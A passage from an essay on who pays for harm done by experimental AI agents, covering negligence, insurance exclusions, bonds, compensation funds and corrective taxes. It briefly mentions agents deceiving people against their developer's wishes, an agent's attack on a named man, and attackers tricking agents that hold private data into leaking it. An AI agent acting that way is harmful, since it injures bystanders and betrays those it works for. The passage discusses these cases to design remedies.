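This also affects how careful she is. Suppose her agent has a 10% chance of causing a $400,000 loss, which again averages $40,000, and she owns only $10,000. Reading the agent's mail would cost her $900 and halve the risk, saving bystanders $20,000 on average. She can lose no more than she owns, so under strict liability reading the mail would save her only about $500, less than it costs. Under negligence, it could free her from liability and save her $1,000, so she reads it. Ramakrishnan cites the incentives of nearly insolvent defendants as a reason to prefer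 negligence. But under either rule, the victims of a $400,000 accident would get at most $10,000.

Compulsory insurance would provide more, if an insurer would sell it to her. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, from a business's general liability policy. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third concerns harm from products and completed work. A gallery whose policy contained the broadest exclusion would probably have no cover for the artist's posters or for a libellous email. With the second, it might still have cover for the damaged wall.

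Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* defines generative AI to include any model that learns from data and can create content or responses, which clearly covers an agent built on a language model. But Verisk's exclusions are optional for insurers, and in July nobody could tell Carrier Management how many had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said that older policies may cover AI because they don't exclude it. The insurer Berkley has gone further than Verisk with an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering company directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. It reportedly applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated.

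Other insurers are offering cover for AI risks. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where they could identify a position on a risk, it was to cover the risk in 53% of cases and to exclude it in 20%, and the rest were unclear. These figures show what insurers say in public, and the share of claims they would pay may be much lower. One company, AIUC, advertises $50 million of liability cover tied to an audit of the customer's AI. HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026, which is probably closer to what a gallery could afford.

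Experimenters may have particular trouble with insurance claims, because insurers cover accidents but generally not intentional acts. If an operator ran an agent to see whether it would misbehave, the insurer could argue that she intended the damage. She would reply that she intended only the trial. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) raises the related question of whether an exclusion applies when an agent deceives people against its developer's wishes. An operator should get her insurer's position in writing before she starts.

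Insurers may also want to change the experiment. Leung and colleagues discuss agents that can see private data, read material from untrusted sources and communicate with outsiders, a combination that lets an attacker trick the agent into leaking the data. They recommend removing one of these three abilities before relying on insurance. The artist's agent arguably has all three, since it has an inbox, reads strangers' replies and writes back. Stopping it from reading replies would make it safer, but the artist would learn much less about how people respond to it.

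*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls insurance exclusions a healthy correction but raises the concern that they leave businesses without protection. It predicts that explicit cover for agents, reaching billions of dollars for large companies, is achievable by 2030, but a small experimenter cannot plan on having such cover.

Insurance can also make operators careless, because somebody else pays for the damage. An insurer can limit this by making the operator pay the first part of each claim or keep certain controls switched on. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers private insurance a more efficient answer to unexpected AI losses than strict liability, and cites car and medical insurance as models. Private insurance works less well for experiments if the potential victims have to buy it, because a café owner would then be paying for the risks of someone else's art project. *Insuring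 emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, which would put more of the cost on the people who create the risk.

### Bonds and compensation funds

An operator who can't find insurance could post a bond, a sum of money that an independent person holds until the time for claims has passed. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents themselves post cryptocurrency as security. A bond gives victims something to claim against even if the operator disappears, as long as the agent can't access it. An agent's wallet is a poor place to keep compensation because the agent could give the money away, as Nik Pash's trading agent did when it gave a fortune to a stranger.

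A bond suits small, predictable losses, such as the cost of cleaning a wall. The artist might be able to post $1,000, particularly if the gallery contributed. She could not post $40,000, and requiring it would limit public experiments to rich people and companies.

A compensation fund could cover larger losses. Haykel describes two American examples. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which the industry funds, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s to people injured by vaccines, without requiring them to prove fault. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

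The vaccine programme shows that lawmakers can shield an industry from lawsuits and still compensate the people it harms, but it is a generous model for experiments with agents. Vaccines protect millions of people, including many who never take them, and few art projects benefit the public as much. The oil spill model fits better because the fund could pay the owner of the wall within weeks and then seek repayment from the artist. It could also pay people like Scott Shambaugh when nobody can identify the operator, perhaps with money from a levy on AI developers.

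Haykel also identifies several problems with such funds. Administrators don't have enough data on harm from agents to set contributions. If membership is voluntary, the safest developers may leave to avoid paying for the rest. Developers may also spend less on safety if a shared fund pays their victims, although recovering the money afterwards, as the oil fund does, would reduce that risk.

### Losses that nobody claims

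All these arrangements depend on victims making claims, but many won't. Suppose an agent emails 50,000 people and each loses two minutes. At $20 an hour, the loss is about 67 cents each and $33,000 in total. Nobody will sue or fill in a form for 67 cents, so the operator is effectively immune.

*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* explains that a tax has an advantage when people who cause harm can escape lawsuits. Liability has the advantage that people pay for the harm that actually happens, so the state doesn't need to predict it. A companion paper, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, notes that governments have used such taxes mainly against pollution. Mass email resembles pollution because it does a little harm to many people. A fee of 67 cents for each message to a stranger would have cost the artist about $400 for her six hundred emails, as much as her agent's allowance for four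 weeks. She would probably have told the agent to email fewer people. But the fee would be the same for a polite email and a cruel one, so anyone who suffered a serious loss should still be able to sue.

Other victims lose a lot and never learn why. If an agent falsely reports that a café has closed, the owner may notice only that business is slow. Suppose victims in the first example claim for only a quarter of the $40,000. The operator then expects to pay $10,000 in compensation and $5,000 in costs. The trial brings her $20,000, so she runs it. Society loses $10,000, just as it would if she had immunity.

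A court could restore the operator's incentive by making her pay four times the damages to those who do sue, but it would have to know how many people had not sued. A duty to notify people would be more useful. Srinivasan (2026) wants lawmakers to require systems that make agents' actions traceable, rather than wait until harm forces courts to improvise. With a complete log, the operator could contact everyone whom the agent had accused of something or whose computer it had entered. She need not write to all six hundred people who received an email, since another message would waste more of their time.

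### Harms that money cannot repair

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable", including human extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. *Insuring emerging risks* recommends wider use of punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. A company would pay more for a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, because no court could collect after the catastrophe itself. This matters far more for tests of models that can hack than for the artist's exhibition.

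A small experiment can also do permanent harm. If an agent publishes someone's medical diagnosis, a court can award damages but cannot make the diagnosis secret again. Including a figure for such harm in the calculation would suggest that enough learning could justify it. It would be better to rule out some acts entirely, for example by preventing the agent from accessing health records or publishing accusations against private individuals.

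No experiment can reduce every risk to zero, and people accept a small risk of death every time they go out on the roads. But most of them also benefit from the roads, whereas someone whose diagnosis appears in a gallery may get nothing from the exhibition.

### Learning whose value appears later

An operator cannot know beforehand what an experiment will teach. A trial with an even chance of producing $120,000 worth of knowledge or none is worth $60,000 on average, though afterwards it will look like either a success or a waste of money. Whoever approves the trial has to use the average, and should get the estimate from someone other than the operator, who has a reason to exaggerate. The estimate should also fall with repetition. The tenth agent to send programmers unwanted thank-you notes will waste as much of their time as the first but teach people less, unless the model has changed a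 great deal.

Waiting to excuse only the experiments that turn out to be valuable would encourage operators to take risks at other people's expense, though it may seem fairer. It might also favour the operators behind the worst incidents. The attack on Shambaugh taught people more than a polite rejection would have done, because it was so nasty. If a court excused operators according to what the public had learned, Rathbun's operator would have a better case than someone whose agent had behaved well.

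A public funder could award a prize for useful results after the trial, once the operator had settled all claims. The operator could then recover what she had paid in compensation, but only if she had discovered something important.
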